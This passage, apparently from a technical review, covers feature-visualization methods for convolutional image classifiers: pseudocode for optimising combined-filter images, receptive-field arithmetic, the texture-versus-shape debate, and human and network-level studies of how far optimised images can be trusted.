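    x = inverse_fourier(w * z), with natural colour correlations
    t = pad x by 16 pixels
    t = shift t by up to 16 pixels
    t = scale t by a random factor from 0.95 to 1.05
    t = rotate t by a random angle from -5 to 5 degrees
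    t = shift t by up to 8 pixels, then crop the padding
    run the network on t as far as layer L
    for each filter k in S:
        r[k] = average of feature map k / M[k]
    J = sum of r[k] over S
    z = z after one Adam step that raises J (learning rate 0.05)

x = inverse_fourier(w * z), with natural colour correlations
run the network on x without transformations and record every r[k]
save x, J, all r[k], the seed and the settings
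```

For the MACO version, replace `w * z` with the fixed magnitudes and adjustable phases, and use the transformations in the second row below.

| Source | Steps | Optimiser and learning rate | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | 2,560 | Adam, 0.05 | Shifts, scaling, rotation |
| Fel and colleagues | 256 | NAdam (a variant of Adam), 1.0 | Noise of up to ±0.1, enlarged crops of about a quarter of the image |
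| Linse and colleagues | 10 or 500 | Gradient scaled to length 1, 25 | None, or blur and small rotations |

The learning rates are not comparable, since one applies to weighted wave coefficients, another to phases and the third to pixels.

### Keeping the layers comparable

The settings to hold fixed across layers are the image size, the wave weights or magnitudes, the transformations, the optimiser, the set of starting images and any later changes to contrast or transparency. Running several starts per layer is practical. Görgün and colleagues timed MACO at 23 to 28 seconds per image, so five starts at each of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers would take about half an hour.

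But identical rescaling and cropping settings suppress the patterns that activate early filters more than those that activate late ones. Rescaling an image by 5% mixes neighbouring pixels, which can erase the one-pixel stripes that activate a first-layer filter while barely changing a cat's ear. MACO's enlarged crops have a stronger effect, because they make a one-pixel line at least two pixels wide before it reaches the network, and a first-layer filter spans only three pixels.

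Dividing by $M_k$ largely keeps a penalty's strength comparable between layers. The number of steps may still need adjusting, because the image can take longer to converge for some layers, and an unfinished image looks like a vague one.

Any tuning by layer should follow a rule that is fixed in advance and does not depend on how the picture looks. For instance, one could stop optimising when $J$ has risen by less than 1% over the last 200 steps. Adjusting a late layer until a cat appears, while leaving the early layers as they are, would build the expected result into the sequence. It is best to publish the untuned sequence alongside the tuned one.

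### Signs of failure

Many failures are visible in the picture, but the same sign can have more than one cause.

| Visible sign | Likely cause | What to check or change |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard or fine grain over the whole image | Uneven gradients from pooling or from filters that skip positions | Larger random shifts; smaller weights for fine waves |
| Flat colour, or areas that still look like the starting noise | No gradient behind the ReLUs; in the first layer, an average that ignores edges | Whether any $r_k$ changed; another start; another objective |
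| Repeated tiles of one motif | An objective that averages over positions | The response at a single position |
| Near-identical images for different target sets | Shared filters, or a regulariser that dominates the picture | The response of each set to the other set's image |
| Different images from different random starts | Several local peaks | $J$ for each start; show all the images |
| A natural-looking picture with low $r_k$ | A prior that outweighs the filters | The same target set with a weaker prior |

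The objective alone can produce repeated tiles, so a picture with twelve eyes is no evidence that the filters respond to groups of eyes. The same caution applies to Zhu and Cangelosi's suggestion that repetition in middle and deep layers may help a network recognise objects in different poses and sizes.

A person may not see what separates two near-identical images, so the difference has to be measured. Görgün and colleagues compared images of five dog breeds by their features near the end of a ResNet-50. Photographs of the breeds formed five clear clusters, while the images from Fourier-based methods fell together at one point, far from all five. For combined images, one can run the image made for "Egyptian cat" through the network and record the responses of the target set for "bus", then test the "bus" image on the "Egyptian cat" set. If each image activates both sets equally, the method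 has not separated the classes at that layer. If each activates its own set much more, the network distinguishes the images by details that a person overlooks.

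## Why the images turn from texture into object parts with depth

Even with the same settings at every layer, combined images tend to change from texture in early layers to object parts in later ones. Some of this change would appear for any class and any target set, because a filter in an early layer receives only a few pixels at a time, so an image made for it cannot depend on anything as large as an ear.

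### How large a patch each filter receives

The size of the receptive field follows from the widths and step sizes of the layers below. Let $q_l$ be the width of the filters or pooling blocks in layer $l$, $s_l$ the number of positions they move at a time, and $d_l$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring responses. Starting from single pixels, with $r_0 = d_0 = 1$, the width of the receptive field is

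$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (q_l - 1)\,d_{l-1}, \qquad d_l = s_l\,d_{l-1}.$$

All filters in VGG-16 are three positions wide and move one position at a time. The first layer, conv1_1, therefore has a receptive field of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 pixels, and the second has 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The pooling step that follows has blocks two positions wide that move two at a time, so it adds one pixel and doubles the distance between responses. Each of the next two layers then adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, which gives 10 and 14. Continuing in this way through the network, whose input is 224 pixels wide, gives these values:

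| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Share of the image's width | Distance between neighbouring responses (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 3 | 1% | 1 |
| conv2_2 | 14 | 6% | 2 |
| conv3_3 | 40 | 18% | 4 |
| conv4_3 | 92 | 41% | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 196 | 88% | 16 |

Most of the growth comes from pooling. Without it, thirteen layers of these filters would reach only 27 pixels.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat's head 150 pixels wide, with ears 50 pixels wide. The first layer whose filters can cover a whole ear is conv4_1, where each filter receives a patch 60 pixels wide. The first that can cover the whole head is conv5_2, where the patch is 164 pixels wide.

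The small patch also limits what a combined image can specify. Write $P_p(x)$ for the patch of image $x$ that feeds position $p$ of the feature map, and $\varphi_k$ for everything the network computes from that patch up to filter $k$. Leaving aside the image's borders, the average response is

$$A_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} \varphi_k\big(P_p(x)\big).$$

This value, like any joint objective built from such averages, depends only on which patches occur and how often. At conv2_2, two images that contain the same 14-pixel patches in the same proportions get the same score, even if only one of them shows a cat. An image defined by small patches and their frequencies is a texture, so early combined images must look like texture whatever the class. The target sets for different classes also overlap in early layers, so the images for a cat and a bus may hardly differ.

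A pattern in the image can still be wider than the receptive field. Neighbouring patches must match where they overlap, so a stripe that suits one patch tends to continue into the next and may cross the whole image. But nothing in the objective makes the stripe end at the outline of an animal.

### Why parts repeat and end up in the wrong place

In late layers, the patch is large enough to contain an eye or an ear, but the objective still averages over positions. If one eye raises a filter's average response by 1, six eyes that do not interfere with one another raise it by about 6, so gradient ascent keeps adding eyes while there is room. A sum over an eye filter and an ear filter has no term for their relative position, so an ear below an eye scores as well as an ear above it.

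Pooling contributes on a smaller scale. If the largest response in a four-cell pooling block is 9, the output is 9 whichever cell holds it. Pooling therefore discards the exact location but keeps a coarse one. After four pooling steps, VGG-16 has a grid of responses 16 pixels apart, and a filter in the last group can combine neighbouring cells of that grid. Such a filter could respond to an eye above a nose but not to an eye below a nose. If the target set contains one, the combined image may show a correctly assembled face, perhaps several times.

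Zhu and Cangelosi found that images made for MobileNet's "ladybug" and "monarch butterfly" logits tended to show several insects, which they took as a sign that the network relies heavily on local features. A simpler explanation is that MobileNet averages its last feature maps over all positions before computing the logits, so a second ladybug raises the "ladybug" logit whether or not the network relies on local features. Zhu and Cangelosi did not test this explanation, and it can't fully account for the repetition. InceptionV3 averages in the same way, yet they found its images more spatially coherent.

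A jumbled combined image may still be faithful to the network, because some classifiers tolerate jumbled photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut photographs into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its original accuracy with a three-by-three grid, but only 28% with a six-by-six grid. On a 224-pixel image, the squares are about 75 pixels wide in the smaller grid and 37 in the larger one. This network therefore depended heavily on structure that survives in 75-pixel squares but not in 37-pixel ones, and much less on how the 75-pixel squares fit together. A combined image from a late layer that shows intact ears in odd places would be consistent with this result.

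### The same order in pictures and in measurements

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* contains the closest published equivalents to a combined-image sequence. To build an atlas of a whole layer, the paper took one activation vector from each of a million photographs, placed similar vectors near one another on a map, averaged the vectors in each cell of a grid, and optimised an image for each average. Every filter in the layer contributes to each image, weighted by its average activation, and no one has to choose a target set.

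In InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the atlas for an early layer (mixed3b) shows textures and simple patterns. A middle layer (mixed4c) shows eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share, and the last layer (mixed5b) shows images much closer to the output classes. Later layers also combine features from earlier ones. Sand and water appear in separate images in mixed4c, both with a strong estimated contribution to the class "sandbar", and appear together in a single image in mixed5b. For "fireboat", the layer mixed4d has separate clusters for windows, cranes and water, and the window cluster contributes more to "streetcar" than to "fireboat". A middle-layer combined image for "fireboat" could therefore include many streetcar features even if the ranking is correct.

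An atlas can show only activation patterns that occur in its sample of photographs. This limits what it covers, but it also keeps out combinations that no photograph would produce, whereas a target set can include them.

For single filters, the receptive-field formula helps explain the progression that Zhu and Cangelosi saw in MobileNet. Receptive fields are 7 to 19 pixels wide in the layers with edges and fine textures, 43 to 123 in those with honeycombs and spirals, and 155 to 251 in those with fur and eyes. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the images by eye, without raters or a measure of complexity. The checkerboards they list among the middle-layer patterns may not be learned features, since some of MobileNet's filters move two positions at a time, a known cause of checkerboards in gradients. Their ResNet50V2 images also progress with depth towards coherent shapes and object parts.

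Measurements on photographs avoid these doubts because they involve no optimisation or regulariser. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, looked for filters in GoogLeNet that respond consistently to wheeled vehicles and to little else. They found none in an early layer (inception-1), where filters could separate only broader groups of classes. They found several in a later layer (inception-6), though some of these also responded strongly to mammals because they detect a pose that the two groups share.

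In their example, the four filters most relevant to "strawberry" in inception-6 respond respectively to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps, and natural objects with a triangular shape. No single filter detects strawberries, but a combined image that activated all four in the same place would probably look like a strawberry. Unripe strawberries and greyscale photographs did not activate the red filter, and the network often misclassified them.

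In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) measured weighted groups of filters. For a concept such as "car", they averaged a layer's responses to example images, subtracted the average response to random images, and used the differences as weights. They then estimated how much the responses that matched these weights contributed to a class. Across the last seven layers of VGG-16, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, the early layers recognised "car" poorly, and the contributions generally grew with depth. However, "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes contributed more to "golf ball" in earlier layers than in the final one. A golf ball's surface is a texture, so its most informative image might come from a layer before the last.

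In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) assigned concepts to every filter, but only in networks of three and five convolutional layers. The smaller network sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. For each filter, they made an image of the pattern it had learned, blended it with the input, and used a trained module to score the result against 21 labelled concepts, from strokes to whole digits. When the input was a 7, filters in the shallower layers scored on many simple concepts, while filters in the last layer scored mostly on "has digit 7". The scores come from running the blended image through the entire network, so they may partly reflect how later layers process a filter's pattern.

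Mu and colleagues also linked concepts in adjacent layers whose scores rose and fell together across images. For instance, they linked a vertical stroke and a curve with a cornered shape, and the cornered shape with the digit 7. When they removed the connections between filters linked in this way, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, once nearly 30% of all connections were gone. Removing nearly 95% of the other connections left it at around 60%. In the larger network, which sorts ten animals into carnivores and herbivores, removing linked connections lowered accuracy to 40%. The classes are split 60 to 40, so a network that always gave the rarer answer would also score exactly 40%. Mu and colleagues instead read the score as damage to the network's semantic structure because it is below chance. Most of the links on the digit task ran both from simple concepts to complex ones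 and back, so the progression from strokes to digits is not simply one-way.

### Depth matters apart from the receptive field

A layer needs a large receptive field to detect large patterns, but having one does not guarantee that it will detect them. Vision transformers help separate the effect of depth from that of receptive field size, because every layer can draw on the entire image. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled single neurons in four vision transformers by matching the photographs that excite each neuron most with words from a list of 20,000. The early layers had fewer than 100 different concepts each, and the late ones had about twice as many. Colours dominated the first layer, textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the later ones. The concepts appeared in the same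 order in a ResNet-50.

The counts cover only neurons with relatively reliable labels, about 310 to 330 of the 768 in each transformer layer. Many neurons in the early layers share a label. For example, 19 neurons in the first layer of one model were labelled "green". Dorszewski and colleagues conclude that building up from simple to complex features is useful even when the architecture does not require it, and that complex concepts may need several non-linear steps.

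A network that uses the same filters several times provides a more direct test. In an ordinary network, each layer has its own filters, so one cannot tell whether a late filter responds to faces because of its weights or because of the processed input it receives. In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks that pass an image through the same block of layers several times, with the same weights each time. They then picked a filter in the block and, for each pass, optimised an image to maximise that filter's response. The images for early passes showed edges and simple textures, and those for later passes showed more complex patterns, much as in an ordinary network of the same depth.

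The filter's weights were identical in every pass, so what it responds to in the photograph must depend on how much processing comes before it. They also checked that the network did not reserve some filters for early passes and others for late ones. On 1,000 test images, many filters had at least 20% as many active positions in their least active pass as in their most active one.

However, regularisation is a serious confound in these pictures. Schwarzschild and colleagues used no smoothness penalty at the first layer and increased it steadily with depth. They did the same with a second regulariser, which matches the colour statistics of the training images. The stronger smoothness penalty alone could account for part of the change from texture to larger patterns.

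Their other measurements do not depend on optimised images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a linear classifier on the output of each block in an ordinary residual network and after each pass in a recurrent one. The table gives the accuracy on test images:

| Network | Block or pass 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 90.6% |
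| Recurrent | 82.3% | 87.5% | 89.4% | 90.3% |

The two networks separate the classes at almost the same rate. By the receptive-field formula, a response at the centre of the image depends on a patch 19 pixels wide after one pass and 35 after two, which is wider than a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image. But accuracy continues to rise at the third and fourth passes.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks to solve mazes. Eight layers are enough for the receptive field to cover a whole small maze, but accuracy continued to rise beyond a depth of 20. To further separate the effect of depth from that of receptive field size, they spaced out the weights of each filter, which widens the receptive field without adding layers. The accuracy of these recurrent networks on small mazes still rose from 75% with 8 layers to 95% with 20. Solving a maze is a different task from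 recognising a cat, but both results suggest that a wide view of the image is not enough without further processing.

How far the progression goes also depends on the task. When Dorszewski and colleagues retrained models to classify blood cells, more neurons responded to colours and textures and fewer to objects, animals and plants. An image sequence for such a network might end with stained blotches and still be accurate.

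### Strong responses and weak ones

Within a single feature map, the strongest responses may carry more information about shape than the rest. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* describes a test of this with texture synthesis in VGG-16. The procedure optimises an image until it matches a photograph's Gram matrices, which record how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responds together:

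$$G_{kl} = \sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j)\,a_l(i,j).$$

The matrix sums over all positions, so it does not record where anything was. The experimenters made one version of the images with all responses and another with the strongest responses in each feature map set to zero. The second version lost much of its structure and looked more like pure texture, even when the matching used the higher layers.

This comparison alone could reflect how much signal was removed rather than what kind. In a second, more informative demonstration, images optimised to match only the strongest responses showed the layout of the scene with few details, while images optimised to match only the remaining responses showed local texture. The evidence in both cases is example pictures.

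This selection picks positions within every feature map, separately for each photograph, whereas a target set picks filters for a whole class and uses all their positions. The result is still relevant to the objective, which averages over each map. A weak response across the whole image can raise that average as much as a strong one in a few places, and that may push combined images towards texture.

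One could instead average only each filter's strongest responses, such as the top 10%, which is about 20 positions in a map of 196. If one eye excites four positions, five eyes account for all 20 and a sixth adds nothing, so this objective would also limit repetition. The published work discussed here includes no test of it on combined images.

### Do classifiers rely on texture?

A late combined image that shows fur but no ears could mean that the method missed the ears, or that the network recognises cats by their fur. For several years, the standard view favoured the second reading. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, while people rely on shape. They had used a neural network to repaint photographs so that each had the shape of one class and the texture of another, and recorded which class the viewer chose. The usual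 score from this test, known as the cue-conflict test, is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t},$$

where $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture.

Burgert and colleagues identify three flaws in the test. The transferred "texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline. It covers the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the image than the shape class. And the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

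They therefore removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. As before, the figures are shares of the accuracy on the original images:

| Viewer | Accuracy kept after shuffling a 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional network | 65% |
| People | 76% |

When they smoothed away texture instead, the ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture, and that better training reduces this dependence.

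The shuffling result is strong evidence that texture alone is not enough, since the small squares preserve texture. The 80% is harder to interpret because smoothing was the milder change. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, on a sample of 800 photographs, a nearly identical filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling the six-by-six grid left only 18% of the shape. A network could keep most of its accuracy by using the remaining texture.

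They also found that models for everyday photographs relied most on shape and those for medical images on colour, while those for satellite and aerial images relied more strongly on texture.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to the score as well as the images. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The test also usually ignores answers outside its small set of classes. When they allowed all answers, convolutional networks identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted set, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% with all answers allowed and 40% with the restricted set, although the images and networks are the same.

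The replacement set has 6,000 images in 20 groups of classes. Ten groups test shape, with objects such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten test texture, with things such as strawberries and brain coral. The same networks averaged 46% on shape and 63% on texture. People agreed with one another far more about what these images showed than about the older ones. The shape result shows that standard convolutional networks can recognise some objects from shape cues alone. The gap between the two averages does not by itself establish a texture bias, because they come from different classes.

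The objection to ratios also applies to the experiment with strong responses. Keeping only the strongest 10% or 20% of responses in an AlexNet or a VGG-16, without retraining, raised the shape bias to about the level of the best vision transformers in the comparison. But the ratio can rise just because the network has become worse at recognising texture. The results after training are less open to this doubt. A ResNet-18 trained with the restriction on ten ImageNet classes recognised 55.4% of images with altered texture, up from 49.3%, and the gain on another ten classes was similar.

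The dispute continues, and Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues for neglecting low-level texture. But neither re-examination supports the argument that ears in a late image are an artefact because these networks use only texture. An image showing only fur also doesn't prove that the network ignores ears, since the filters, the averaging or the regulariser could each produce such an image.

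### What an unreadable early image leaves open

An early layer may contain information about cats and buses even if its images for the two classes look the same. Each image maximizes the average responses of perhaps ten filters. The information may lie in other filters, in where the responses occur, or in moderate differences across many filters, which an image made by maximizing responses would not show.

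A linear probe tests for the information directly. It is a linear classifier trained on a layer's responses to labelled photographs, the same kind of classifier that can supply scores for ranking filters. Its accuracy on new photographs shows how much class information a weighted sum of the responses can extract. Because the probe is linear, it can't build a complicated cat detector of its own from those responses.

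Schwarzschild and colleagues trained linear classifiers, known as linear probes, after each block. After one pass through the recurrent block, the probe was right 82% of the time, compared with 90% after the last pass and 10% for guessing. The filters' images still showed edges and simple textures after that first pass, so most of the class information that a linear classifier could extract was available when the images showed no objects.

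The contrast is smaller with ImageNet's thousand classes than with CIFAR-10's ten. Alsallakh and colleagues found that probes on early layers could separate broad groups of classes almost as well as the output layer, but that separating closely related classes required deeper layers. An early layer of an ImageNet network may contain enough information to tell cats from buses but not an Egyptian cat from a tabby. For a few visually simple classes, such as "ping-pong ball", a probe on a middle layer of GoogLeNet was more accurate than the network's own output.

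For a combined-image sequence, two probes are worth training at each layer, one on all the filters and one on the target set alone. If only the first recognises the class, the problem is the ranking or the size of the set, and a clearer picture would not help. If both recognise the class but the image is unreadable, the chosen filters carry information that the picture does not show. The probes do not show whether later layers use that information.

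## What experiments say about trusting optimised images

Linear probes work on photographs, but a network may process optimised images differently. A reader who sees whiskers in a combined image usually wants to conclude that the target set also responds to whiskers in photographs. Since 2020, researchers have examined this inference with human participants, measurements inside networks and a mathematical proof. Nearly all of this work concerns single filters or single class logits, so its relevance to combined images is partly inferred.

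### The case for optimised images

*Feature Visualization* gives the main argument for optimisation, which is that it separates what causes a filter's response from what merely accompanies the cause. Suppose every photograph of a wheel in a collection also shows road. The photographs that most excite a wheel filter will then contain roads, and so will those that most excite a road filter. Gradient ascent starts from noise and, apart from the regulariser's effects, adds only what raises the response, so it can produce wheels for the wheel filter and asphalt for the road filter.

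Optimised images can also suggest hypotheses to check against photographs. For one filter in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, a single optimised image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the filter detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimised several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, which suggested that the filter was responding to fur. Photographs that activated the filter broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. However, rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated things into the images.

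Optimised images have another advantage over photographs for studying combinations of filters. A researcher can add one more filter to the objective to find out how an image would have to change for that filter to respond as well. A collection of photographs may contain no suitable example.

### Predicting a filter's response

If an optimised image shows what a filter detects, people who have seen it should be able to predict which photographs excite the filter. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on single filters from many layers of GoogLeNet. In the basic task, participants saw nine reference images that excite a filter strongly and nine that excite it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs excites it more. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time.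 The reference images were either optimised images made with the method of *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet.

| Reference images | Participants in the experiment | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strong | 23 | 64% | 73% |

People who saw no reference images did little better than chance. Optimised images therefore help people judge how a filter responds to photographs, but other photographs help more. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. The bottom row is the closest to a combined-image sequence, which usually shows one picture per layer and no images that excite the filters only weakly.

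Experts did no better than lay people. Filters that the researchers had picked for their readable images gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not significant. Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues argue that the purpose of the images is to explain how a network behaves on natural input. They acknowledge that they made the task as easy as possible by taking the test photographs from the extremes of each filter's range. They also tested only one way of making the optimised images, and people later preferred the VITAL images of Görgün and colleagues.

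The result also holds for networks other than GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same task on 767 single units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. For every network, people scored about 80% with photographs as references and lower with optimised images. Scores were no better for larger networks or larger training sets, and the newest designs tested did worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Accuracy fell sharply when the test photographs produced less extreme responses in the units.

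Of the nine networks tested, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples stood out because its optimised images were substantially more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. Tiny coordinated changes to the pixels affect such a network less, so gradient ascent is less able to rely on noise. Someone free to choose the network for a combined-image sequence might therefore prefer a robust one, but the sequence would then describe that network and not the ordinary version. The nine networks did not include VGG-16.

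A more recent control experiment casts doubt on how much of these scores reflects understanding. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of each filter's activation range. Those photographs carry almost no information about what the filter detects, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer.

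Participants were probably working by elimination. They could still see the weakly activating references, and someone who sees corn among them can reject a test photograph of corn without knowing what the filter does respond to. With proper references, participants had scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the gain is 23 points for the ResNet-50 and about 26 for the transformer, which puts the transformer ahead.

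The control used only photographs, so it does not measure how much elimination contributed to the scores with optimised images. The bottom row of the table had no weakly activating references, so elimination was not possible. Photographs still led by nine points, which makes that row the most convincing part of the comparison.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A person can choose correctly between two photographs without knowing what causes a filter to respond. They could pick the right one because it contains a road, even if the filter responds only to wheels. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested directly whether optimised images help people understand what causes a response, again with single filters in GoogLeNet.

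They took a photograph that strongly excites a filter and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the response most, and in the other, where it reduced the response least. Participants chose the copy that they thought still excited the filter more. The study involved 323 crowd workers, divided into groups that saw different reference images, and two of the researchers. The crowd workers' results were:

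| Reference images | Correct answers (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, photographs blurred outside the key area, or a mixture of optimised images and photographs | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

People can score 60% without any reference images, perhaps because they expect the main object in a photograph to matter. Optimised images raised that score by about seven percentage points. Photographs helped almost as much, although they are supposed to make it harder to tell causes from things that merely appear alongside them. Showing both kinds together, as many researchers recommend, did not improve scores further.

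The task may be too coarse to reveal the advantage that defenders of optimisation have in mind. A square 90 pixels wide that hides an eye usually hides much of the face too, so a participant can answer correctly without knowing which of the two the filter detects. A smaller patch, or an edit that removed the eye and left the face, would be a more demanding test. The study shows that optimised images give people no measurable advantage in judging the causal effects of large changes, but small changes remain untested.

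The MACO experiment with 174 people used the same task, and the images improved predictions about class logits. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also reports the experiment, suggests repeating it with meaningful directions in a layer instead of single units. That would be close to testing combined images on people. Borowski and colleagues had also left combinations of units to future work.

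### A human study of combinations

Colin and colleagues studied combinations, but in vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on the last layer of six models, so that each feature was a weighted combination of neurons, and tested how well people understood these features. One group clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought a feature would respond. Another described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 377 participants.

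In the table, a location score of 50 is chance level and 100 is the maximum. Agreement is the average similarity, measured by a language model, between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
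| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Every location score is well above 50, so people can evidently learn something about a weighted combination. But their confidence was a poor guide, since they felt surest about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately and described least consistently. Features that respond in small, well-defined areas tended to be easier to understand.

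The study does not isolate the effect of the optimised images. Participants always saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and nine heat maps marking where the feature responds. The photographs and heat maps might have been enough on their own.

### Does the network process optimised images like photographs?

Human predictions depend on eyesight as well as on the images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested optimised images without human participants. They argue that if an optimised image for "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does.

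They picked ten classes at random and made ten images for each class logit of GoogLeNet. At each layer, they compared the responses to an optimised image with the responses to photographs of the same class, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two lists put the responses in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They then placed the result on a scale between two reference values:

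$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{opt}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{opt}}$ is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average between photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. As an invented example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, cat and aeroplane photographs at 0.20, and an optimised cat image and a cat photograph at 0.21, then $s = 0.1$.

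Through the first two thirds of the network, $s$ stayed near zero, meaning that an optimised cat image was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail this test by recalculating the reference values with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, the network's responses to photographs of the same class from these collections were still much more alike than its responses to optimised images and ImageNet photographs. So the failure is not explained by the images being unfamiliar in the way these photographs are, although optimised images may simply differ from ImageNet much more than either collection does.

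Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how a network processes natural images. Their measurement supports a slightly weaker claim, because it compares responses position by position. One early layer contributes 802,816 numbers (64 feature maps of 112 by 112). The ranking of those numbers will differ between an optimised image with six scattered eyes and a photograph with two eyes in the middle, even if the same filters respond to both. Averages over each feature map might agree better. The similarity scale also magnifies noise in any layer where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes, and the researchers left out a few layers where the gap was below 0.01. The low similarity in the middle layers is still hard to dismiss, because filters there respond to parts of objects, which optimised images and photographs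 of cats should share.

Passing this test would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues give an example in which all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. An optimised image of a realistic cow on grass would pass, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

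This experiment is relevant to combined images even though it used single logits. GoogLeNet averages each of its last feature maps and computes a class logit as a weighted sum of these averages. The image for a logit is therefore also a combined image for all the filters in the last convolutional layer, weighted by the classifier's weights, some of which are negative. Nobody has run the comparison for target sets in earlier layers. If combined images for those sets also fail it, they would show one way to excite the target set, but not how a photograph of a cat excites it.

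### What a maximum can guarantee

The same paper also analyses the problem mathematically. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's response to the image $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Assume that optimisation works perfectly and gives the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with both values. The question is how well anyone could then predict $f(x)$ for a new image.

Guessing the midpoint between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without strong additional knowledge about $f$, no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. The proof constructs pairs of functions that share the same maximum and minimum but disagree in between. To see how it works, let an "image" be a single number, with the minimum of 0 at $x = 0.2$ and the maximum of 1 at $x = 0.8$. Two functions that fit are

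$$f_1(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le 0.5 \\ (x-0.5)/0.3 & 0.5 < x < 0.8 \\ 1 & x \ge 0.8 \end{cases} \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le 0.2 \\ (x-0.2)/0.3 & 0.2 < x < 0.5 \\ 1 & x \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

At $x = 0.5$, the first function gives 0 and the second gives 1. A prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in either case, and any other prediction is worse for one of them. Nobody could tell whether the response at that point is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Both functions are made of straight pieces and never decrease, so knowing that a unit has these properties would not help. A network with ReLUs can compute both.

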